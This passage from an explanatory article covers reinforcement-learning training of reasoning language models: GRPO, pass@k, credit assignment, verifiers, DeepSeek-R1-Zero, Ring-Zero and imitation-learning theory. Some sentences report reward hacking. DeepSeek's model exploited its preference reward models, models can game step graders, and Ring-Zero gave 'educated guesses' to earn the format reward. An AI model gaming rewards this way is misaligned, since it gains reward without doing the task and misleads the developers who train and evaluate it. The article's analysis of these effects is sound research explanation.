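The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had generated them. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a successful rollout's ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, making the rollout more likely no longer raises the objective. The same is true of making a failed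 rollout less likely once its ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon$.

A typical value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, but DeepSeek used 10 for the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1. A successful rollout could therefore become 11 times as likely before clipping applied, and the lower limit had no effect. DeepSeek reports that smaller values cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones could make training unstable.

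The last term is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, much like the one in RLHF. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, $\beta = 0.001$, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

### When every attempt fails

A group with no correct rollout teaches a GRPO model nothing, and for hard problems most groups are like this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

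$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 16, the chance that a group contains at least one success is about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, the program generates and checks 16 rollouts, and the model learns nothing from them. Going to 64 rollouts raises the chance to 47%. At $p$ = 0.1%, a group of 16 contains a success less than 2% of the time. In the essay *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes training as being "jerked around", since a batch gives either almost no information or a sudden spike.

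Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models on a deliberately trivial task, producing a particular movie quote about a box of chocolates. The reward was 1 for the exact words and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty on length. Qwen2-7B, which had about a 3.5% chance of success at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but copies of models that the team first trained to avoid the quote failed to learn it too.

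Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, refining the algorithm will not help. Developers can bring in help from outside the basic loop by starting RL with a more capable model, training the model on worked examples first (a "cold start"), or supplying hints.

Problems that are too easy also waste computing. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a success rate of 0 or 1 gives every rollout zero advantage. It proposes keeping only prompts of intermediate difficulty and updating the selection during training. As a model improves, some prompts become too easy, and others that were too hard enter the intermediate range.

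Researchers also use pass@k to measure finished models. To estimate it from $n$ rollouts of which $c$ are correct, they compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ rollouts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. They do this for each problem and then take the average. The result shows something that accuracy hides. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves each of them half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is over 99.9%. Training can therefore raise accuracy while lowering pass@k, by making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve and less likely to stumble on answers to the rest.

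### Which problems should count most?

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. Davis and Recht show that, with large groups, GRPO raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for each prompt instead of $p$ or $\log p$. All three functions increase with $p$, so on a single prompt they pose the same problem. On a mixture they multiply the gradient of $p$ by different amounts:

| Chance of success | Plain RL: $1$ | GRPO: $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Logarithm: $1/p$ |
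|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both the hardest problems and those the model has almost mastered. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings to plain RL, because a flexible enough model reaches the optimum of each by putting all its probability on correct answers. They acknowledge that the choice of weighting may affect how training reaches that optimum.

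It does seem to, at least for small models. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the logarithm, because

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

Plain RL raises only the first term, pass@1. The logarithm also rewards raising the chance of at least one success in many attempts, which matters most when successes are rare. With $N$ rollouts, averaging over only the successful ones instead of dividing by $N$ captures the first $N$ terms, so more sampling changes the training objective as well as reducing noise.

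They trained 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on about 50,000 math problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Their method, MaxRL, matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it also improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO model, while GRPO often lowered pass@k at large $k$. With a much smaller model on GSM8K, GRPO reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and kept improving. This fits Davis and Recht's caveat, since the two methods may lead to the same solution in theory, but a real run stops well before reaching it.

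However, a group with no successes contributes nothing, whatever its weight. *SERA* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of rollouts, MaxRL still gives the hardest prompts too little weight because so many of their groups have no successes. It proposes moving rollouts from easy prompts to hard ones within the same total budget.

### What failures add

If filtered imitation and RL push a model in the same direction, failed attempts may not be worth learning from. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared methods that learn from failed attempts with methods that do not. They trained two models on a large collection of math problems, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. RAFT is their name for rejection sampling repeated throughout training, and RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and clipping.

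| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | successes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | successes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | both | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | both | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | both | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the loop itself. RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed down. By then its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, had fallen sharply. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps mainly by keeping the model's attempts varied, so it keeps finding new solutions.

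They also found that prompts with only wrong answers can harm training. In the version without a baseline, a correct rollout scored +1 and an incorrect one −1, so training on these prompts made every sampled answer less likely without indicating a better one. Removing them helped more than any other change, so Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to giving them no weight. That explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean also reduces the scores for such prompts to zero, and the version that made only this change did not improve.

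In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on failures alone, using 7,500 competition problems with eight rollouts each. Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained this way had a higher pass@$k$ than the base model at nearly every $k$ up to 256, and its pass@1 was comparable to that of models trained with PPO or GRPO. Training on successes alone raised pass@1 but reduced pass@$k$ below the base model's for $k$ above 8.

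The result is surprising because the two kinds of training have exactly the same gradient when averaged over all possible rollouts. The probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Any difference in their results must come from working with limited samples over many updates.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at single tokens. Suppose the next token could begin either of two correct approaches or a wrong one. If the program samples one correct approach and rewards it, the update lowers the probability of everything else, including the other correct approach. The rewarded approach is then more likely to be sampled and rewarded again in the next batch. If the program samples the wrong approach and penalizes it, the update shifts probability to the alternatives, with more going to those the model already favors.

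This works only if the model's other guesses are good. Both models Zhu and colleagues used were from the Qwen family and already strong in mathematics. Weaker guesses may be part of the reason Xiong and colleagues found prompts with only wrong attempts so harmful in their tests on a small Llama model.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the good and bad steps of a rollout the same score. If a model makes an algebra error, notices it and recovers, training reinforces the error along with the recovery. If it reasons well for 500 tokens and then copies the wrong number, training discourages all 500. Deciding which steps led to the outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

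Karpathy objected to this in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He gave the example of a hundred attempts at a math problem, three of which reach the right answer, and complained that RL then makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because perhaps a minute of work yields a single number. Karpathy calls RL "terrible" for this reason, though he thinks the imitation that came before it was much worse.

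The usual reply is that much of the noise cancels out. Suppose 400 of 1,000 rollouts for one problem make the same wrong turn, and 40 of them recover and succeed, while 210 of the other 600 succeed. The overall success rate is 25%, so the GRPO advantages are again +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. The advantages of the 400 rollouts with the wrong turn add up to about −139, and those of the other 600 add up to about +139. Training does reinforce the error in the 40 rollouts that recover, as Karpathy says, but it discourages the error overall.

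*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that when several rollouts begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect scores the shared part by their average reward. If three rollouts share an opening and two succeed, its score is two thirds. After the rollouts diverge, each continuation is scored only by its own result. The paper also finds that shared openings are common in practice.

Even with more sampling, averaging discourages a step only if the step lowers the chance of success. A pointless but harmless detour gets an average push of zero, so it can stay in the model's reasoning indefinitely. Real groups contain about 16 rollouts, not 1,000, so on any one problem luck can easily outweigh the effect of a step. The luck has to cancel out over many problems where similar steps occur.

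In practice, training works despite the noise. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that strong gains can appear in as few as ten RL steps. With DeepSeek's batch size, the checker gives 5,120 right-or-wrong verdicts in ten steps, which is at most 5,120 bits, less than the text of a page. That little information could hardly teach a model mathematics from scratch, but it could be enough to select among abilities the model gained in earlier training.

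Assigning credit to individual steps can still help. *VinePPO* samples fresh rollouts from intermediate steps of a solution. If the success rate falls from 60% before a step to 20% after it, the step was probably a mistake. This method outperformed PPO on GSM8K and MATH and ran in as little as a third of the time, despite the extra sampling. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) instead gives a step more credit when later reasoning uses its result, which targets the harmless detours that averaging leaves alone. A second model can also grade each step, but the model being trained can learn to game such a grader.

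### What can serve as a verifier?

How much bad reasoning gets rewarded also depends on the verifier. For mathematics, the usual check is answer matching. DeepSeek instructed the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. The program has to accept different ways of writing the same value, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Answer matching takes little compute and its results are hard to dispute, but it doesn't check the reasoning, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also pass.

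For programming, the verifier compiles the code and runs it on a set of test cases. The test cases cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on others.

The strictest checkers are proof checkers such as Lean. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the software checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The model therefore can't earn a reward with a lucky guess or a faulty step, though a rewarded proof may contain useless steps. However, somebody has to translate the problem into the formal language first, and if the translation is wrong, the model proves the wrong theorem.

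Many requests have a good reference answer but no check of this kind. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tried training without one. They had a model write a chain of thought, then rewarded it according to the log-probability it gave the reference answer afterward. The chance of reproducing a long answer word for word is practically zero whatever the reasoning, so a reward based on exact matches gives no signal. The logarithm of that chance still shows whether one chain of thought made the answer more likely than another did.

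On math problems with short answers, this worked as well as or slightly better than right-or-wrong rewards. On long answers such as written proofs, it did about as well as SFT without chain of thought, and the chains of thought shrank during training until very little remained.

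## What happened when models skipped human demonstrations?

The sampling loop does not need worked solutions, so a developer can leave them out. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this at large scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. It hypothesized in *DeepSeek-R1* that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. Human solutions often omit the points where the writer checked a step or reconsidered an approach, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either. DeepSeek therefore skipped SFT and applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

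### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. To get answers from a base model, DeepSeek put each question inside a short template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant thinks first and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The template included no advice on how to reason.

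The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because R1-Zero might exploit them. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

The 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions, took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek says the run made 1.6 passes through its training questions, which implies a set of about 208,000. But it describes fewer than 90,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an analysis by outside researchers, lists the data as coming "from unknown sources". Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the run exactly, even though DeepSeek published the finished model.

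DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest of 30 problems with numerical answers. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of RL. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human contestants. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier problems and rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest.

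Some of the AIME problems may have been in the pre-training text, which runs up to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question, but concedes that this misses paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics contest held after that date, is a cleaner test, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a large base model can learn to solve hard problems without human demonstrations. There is less evidence that demonstrations would have held it back, because DeepSeek does not report the same RL run on a copy first trained on human solutions. The nearest comparison is DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after ordinary SFT and RL, which scored 39.2% on AIME 2024. But its RL also differed in kind and amount, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT.

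### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek also found that words suggesting second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply in frequency after update 8,000.

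DeepSeek's best-known example comes from a partly trained version of the model. The problem asked for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

for $a > 1$. The model squared both sides twice, reached an equation with $x^4$ in it, and later wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation. DeepSeek calls this an aha moment for the researchers as well, since nobody had taught the model to reconsider. As a piece of mathematics it is less impressive. The model starts again by squaring both sides, exactly as before, and the passage DeepSeek prints stops before an answer.

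DeepSeek attributes the growth in response length solely to the model's own adaptation, but its engineers also raised the rollout limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates. DeepSeek notes that accuracy and length both jumped at that point, and the model's use of "wait" rose sharply at about the same time. The higher limit does not explain the steady growth in length before then.

### Why DeepSeek put fine-tuning back

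R1-Zero was not much use as a general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the pre-training text, which was mostly in those two languages. DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to fix these problems, using two rounds of SFT and two of RL.

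DeepSeek-R1's training began with a cold start of several thousand examples. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while the new examples used "I" because users find it more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style reflects its own design choices and does not show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

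RL came next. It used the same kinds of checks as before, plus a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward stopped the model from mixing languages, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

DeepSeek then sampled solutions from the resulting model and filtered them, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. For this second round of SFT, it went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on the 800,000 examples. This discarded the parameters from the earlier RL, so the results of that RL carried over only through the examples.

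The last step was another 1,700 updates of RL. Checkers scored answers to the reasoning problems, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 updates, because the model began to exploit them when it trained on them for longer. In one longer run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

The table shows scores after each step. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often another model picks the tested model's answers to general requests as better.

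| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | first RL | 74.0% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 64.6% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | second RL | 79.8% | 78.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

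The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later steps recovered the AIME score. The finished R1 still trailed R1-Zero by 9 points on CNMO and by 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, though it was far better at programming. The lower scores fit the hypothesis that a style chosen by people can hurt performance, at least in mathematics. But the cold start was a poor test of human demonstrations, because R1-Zero wrote the solutions and people mainly changed the wording.

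### Should a smaller model practice or copy?

The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, also compares RL with distillation. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with more than 10,000 RL updates on mathematics, programming and science problems. It trained another copy by SFT alone on the 800,000 examples made for R1.

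| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation beat direct RL on every test and needed far less computing. However, most of the text the small model learned from came from a larger model trained with RL, so distillation still depended on RL. DeepSeek likewise concludes that distillation is the more efficient choice for a small model, but that surpassing existing teacher models may still take larger base models and more RL.

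Early in the project, DeepSeek-AI tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models started repeating themselves. Substantial gains appeared only at 32 billion parameters and above. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, did work, so size is not the whole explanation.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a model's knowledge matters as well as its size. RL barely improved Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model, but improved it much more after further pre-training on mathematical text.

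### Did the base model already reconsider?

Liu and colleagues also looked for aha moments before any RL. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with the R1-Zero template, then used a keyword list and a language model to search its answers for self-reflection. They found a fair amount. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. Nearly all the other base models they examined showed similar behavior.

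RL therefore did not create self-reflection in R1-Zero, but it made it much more common, as DeepSeek's word counts also show. It is less clear whether self-reflection helps. When Liu and colleagues ran the finished R1-Zero on the same questions, answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This comparison can't establish whether self-reflection helps, because a model may reflect most often on the problems it finds hardest.

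They also found that Qwen2.5 models, which most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used, answer questions readily without a template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks without a template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. If RL starts from 0.0%, much of the apparent gain may only restore an ability that the template had disrupted. This affects R1-Zero itself less, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was the least inclined of the tested models to answer questions without a template and so was much closer to a pure text predictor.

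### Did the algorithm make the answers longer?

The growth in length may also come partly from GRPO. The version Liu and colleagues analyze divides each rollout's update by its number of tokens. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.00058 when the rollout is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that when it is 10,000 tokens long. The update therefore discourages long failures more weakly than short ones, so wrong answers can get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

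Liu and colleagues removed this division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both algorithms. Answers grew at first in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter. For a small model, the algorithm therefore accounts for only part of the growth. Its effect on R1-Zero is uncertain because nobody has repeated that run with Dr. GRPO. DeepSeek's published formula also treats each rollout as a whole and shows no division by length.

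### Had the base model read other models' reasoning?

R1-Zero skipped SFT, but its base model may have seen demonstrations in pre-training. DeepSeek took the pre-training text from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-written text. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also says the large amount of mathematics and code in the pre-training text helped the model generate plausible solutions for RL to select from.

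To answer this objection, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so its training text could not have included reasoning models' long chains of thought. After about 10,000 RL updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2-Math could still have learned from the shorter step-by-step answers of earlier models such as GPT-4.

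Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a model of the same name, provides a stronger test. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them per token. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, news and public code. The company added no text generated by language models, tried to remove any already in its sources, and avoided public training datasets. It then mid-trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. Microsoft says the model started RL "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces".

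MAI-Thinking-1's scores rose steadily over thousands of RL updates, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. It finished with 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. These scores are far above those of R1-Zero's generation, so a model can become very good at mathematics without copying another model's reasoning.

Some machine-written pages probably remained in the pre-training data, since no filter can find every one among trillions of tokens. The scores also reflect more than a single RL run on a base model. Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them, and it used self-distillation along the way. Microsoft removed machine demonstrations as far as it could, but the pre-training text still contained plenty of reasoning by people, presumably including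 forum posts in which somebody notices a mistake and starts again.

### The same experiment with a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a larger model. The researchers, mostly from Ant Group and Renmin University of China, applied RL to two base models, with one trillion and 104 billion parameters. Like DeepSeek, they used 16 rollouts per question and rewarded accuracy and format. When the problems became too hard for simple answer matching, they had a language model compare each answer with the known one. They limited responses to about 4,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit every 800 updates until it reached 64,000.

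| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion, RL only | 71.2% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| 104 billion, SFT on an RL-trained model's solutions | 86.2% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| 1 trillion, RL only | 89.1% | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| 1 trillion, SFT on its own shortened solutions | 92.3% | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| 1 trillion, further RL | 93.5% | 92.5% | 78.1% |

With RL alone, the larger model did much better than the smaller one on HMMT, a harder mathematics tournament, and needed fewer updates (3,600 against 5,200). Like Qwen2.5-32B, the smaller model learned more from copying than from RL.

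Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024, which rose early in the run and then leveled off while ordinary accuracy kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which the model begins to solve problems it previously could not, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it solves the same problems more reliably.

"Discovery" may overstate what happened in the first phase. Tang and colleagues think RL brings out abilities that lay dormant after pre-training but cannot supply mathematical ideas that pre-training left out. The early rise also coincided with longer response limits, which would let the model finish solutions that previously did not fit. The improvement is still a real change, since the base model had often failed even with 1,024 attempts.

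The larger model began to number its steps, check its results and try a second approach without any reward for doing so. The team had needed an extra, hand-designed reward to get structured answers and self-checking from the 104-billion-parameter model. The larger model also had less useful habits, such as swearing at its mistakes and praising its own ideas, which Tang and colleagues trace to internet forums in the pre-training text.

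The model also guessed when an answer was getting long. When the problem was to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal, its output mentioned the time already invested and gave 20 as an "educated guess". The correct number is 110. The reward explains this habit, since an unfinished rollout earns nothing, while a guess in the right format earns the format reward and might also be correct.

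The team's tests on the 104-billion-parameter model complicate the earlier explanation for why answers grew longer. Dividing each rollout's update by its length kept answers about the same length, and giving every token equal weight made them grow. Liu and colleagues had found nearly the reverse with a much smaller model. One possible reason is that equal weight per token gives long rollouts more total influence, which would lengthen answers when long rollouts mostly succeed and shorten them when they mostly fail.

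Much of the added length was wasted. Answers kept growing even on simple questions that the model already got right on the first attempt. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward.

Tang and colleagues brought SFT back partly because their model's reasoning was long and repetitive. They took the shortest correct solution to each problem from the RL-trained model, had the model cut whatever it judged redundant, and trained the original base model on the result. This raised the AIME 2026 score from 84.2% to 88.1% and made further RL more stable. DeepSeek had also returned to its base model for a second round of SFT. In both projects, nearly all the reasoning in the SFT examples came from models already trained with RL.

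## When should practice beat imitation in theory?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Ring-Zero learned to solve hard problems with RL alone, but those runs do not show whether imitating good human solutions would have worked as well. There are four theoretical reasons why it might not. A model trained by imitation may accumulate small errors over a long answer, and its teachers may limit how good it gets. Learning to check answers may be easier than learning to write them. SFT also spreads probability over all its examples, while RL can settle on one good answer. Each argument depends on conditions that do not always hold.

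### Do small errors build up?

An imitator trains on text in which the expert took every earlier step. When it works alone, it took every earlier step itself. One bad step can put it in a situation that the training data never covered, where another bad step is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

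$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, and $\epsilon$ is how often the imitator chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters.

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on 1 step in 1,000. If it recovers at once, each mistake affects only that step, but if it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is wrong too.

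| Length of the task | Average wrong steps, instant recovery | Average wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Lengthening the task from 10 to 100 steps makes the loss without recovery about 90 times larger. The growth slows after that only because the imitator can't get more steps wrong than the task contains.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner attempts the task, and the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Those corrections join the dataset, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. If the learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

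$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over right afterward. When the expert can get back on track within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to length. When one slip ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the square returns.

RL also trains on situations the learner reaches, but DAgger's bound does not directly apply to it. DAgger relies on an expert to supply the right action at every step, while a verifier in RL usually gives one score at the end. On-policy distillation is the closest match to DAgger among language-model methods because the learner gets guidance on every token.

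Recovery also works differently in text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a language model can only add tokens, so it cannot take back a wrong line unless it has some way to backtrack. Reasoning models can backtrack by writing "wait" and starting again. The argument from compounding error is therefore most convincing for long chains of thought, where recovery is possible but polished human demonstrations usually leave it out.

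### When longer answers need no more examples

The quadratic penalty is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the older analysis counts an imitator's wrong choices, while language models train on the cross-entropy loss. Minimizing that loss fits the probability of whole demonstrations. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

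$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula $J$ is expected reward instead of cost, $\hat\pi$ is the imitator, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, $R = 1$, and longer tasks need no more demonstrations than shorter ones. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals the length of the task, and the loss grows in proportion to that length.

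The proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. The imitator and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and it bounds the total loss.

The two bounds are compatible because longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as length grows, even with the same number of demonstrations. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps cuts the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the average number of wrong steps without recovery is about 48 for the longer task. This is ten times the average for the 100-step task, so the loss again grows in proportion to length.

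This result assumes that the learner could in principle reproduce the expert exactly. If it cannot, some error per step remains however many demonstrations it sees, and that error can again be multiplied by the length. A small model that copies long reasoning traces from a much larger one may well have this problem, which would fit the poor scores that Li and colleagues found for such models. The result also assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

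An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. When every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length of the task, even if the learner could represent the expert. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot prevent this growth in general.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. Networks that imitated experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game matched the expert about as closely in long episodes as in short ones. But in a simple text task, closing a series of open brackets in the right order, the loss relative to the expert rose with length. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings. Solving real mathematical problems is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because longer problems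 are often harder.

Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which interaction helps for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first step is complicated and partly random, but a simple second step can correct whatever happened in the first. An imitator without access to the expert has to use most of its data to learn the first step, but a learner that can ask the expert for corrections can skip that and learn the second step instead. They call the example somewhat contrived, but solutions to math problems may be similar, since the exact wording of an opening sentence is hard to predict and rarely matters.

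### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

The best-known evidence that human examples can hold a program back comes from the board game Go. DeepMind (2017) explains that earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games played by people. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

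The two programs in that match differed in many ways, so it was not a clean test. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves. This network played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training, even though the network trained on human moves was always better at predicting the professional's move (54.3% of positions, against 49.0%).

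Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order than people do. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that were new to human players. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern people learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

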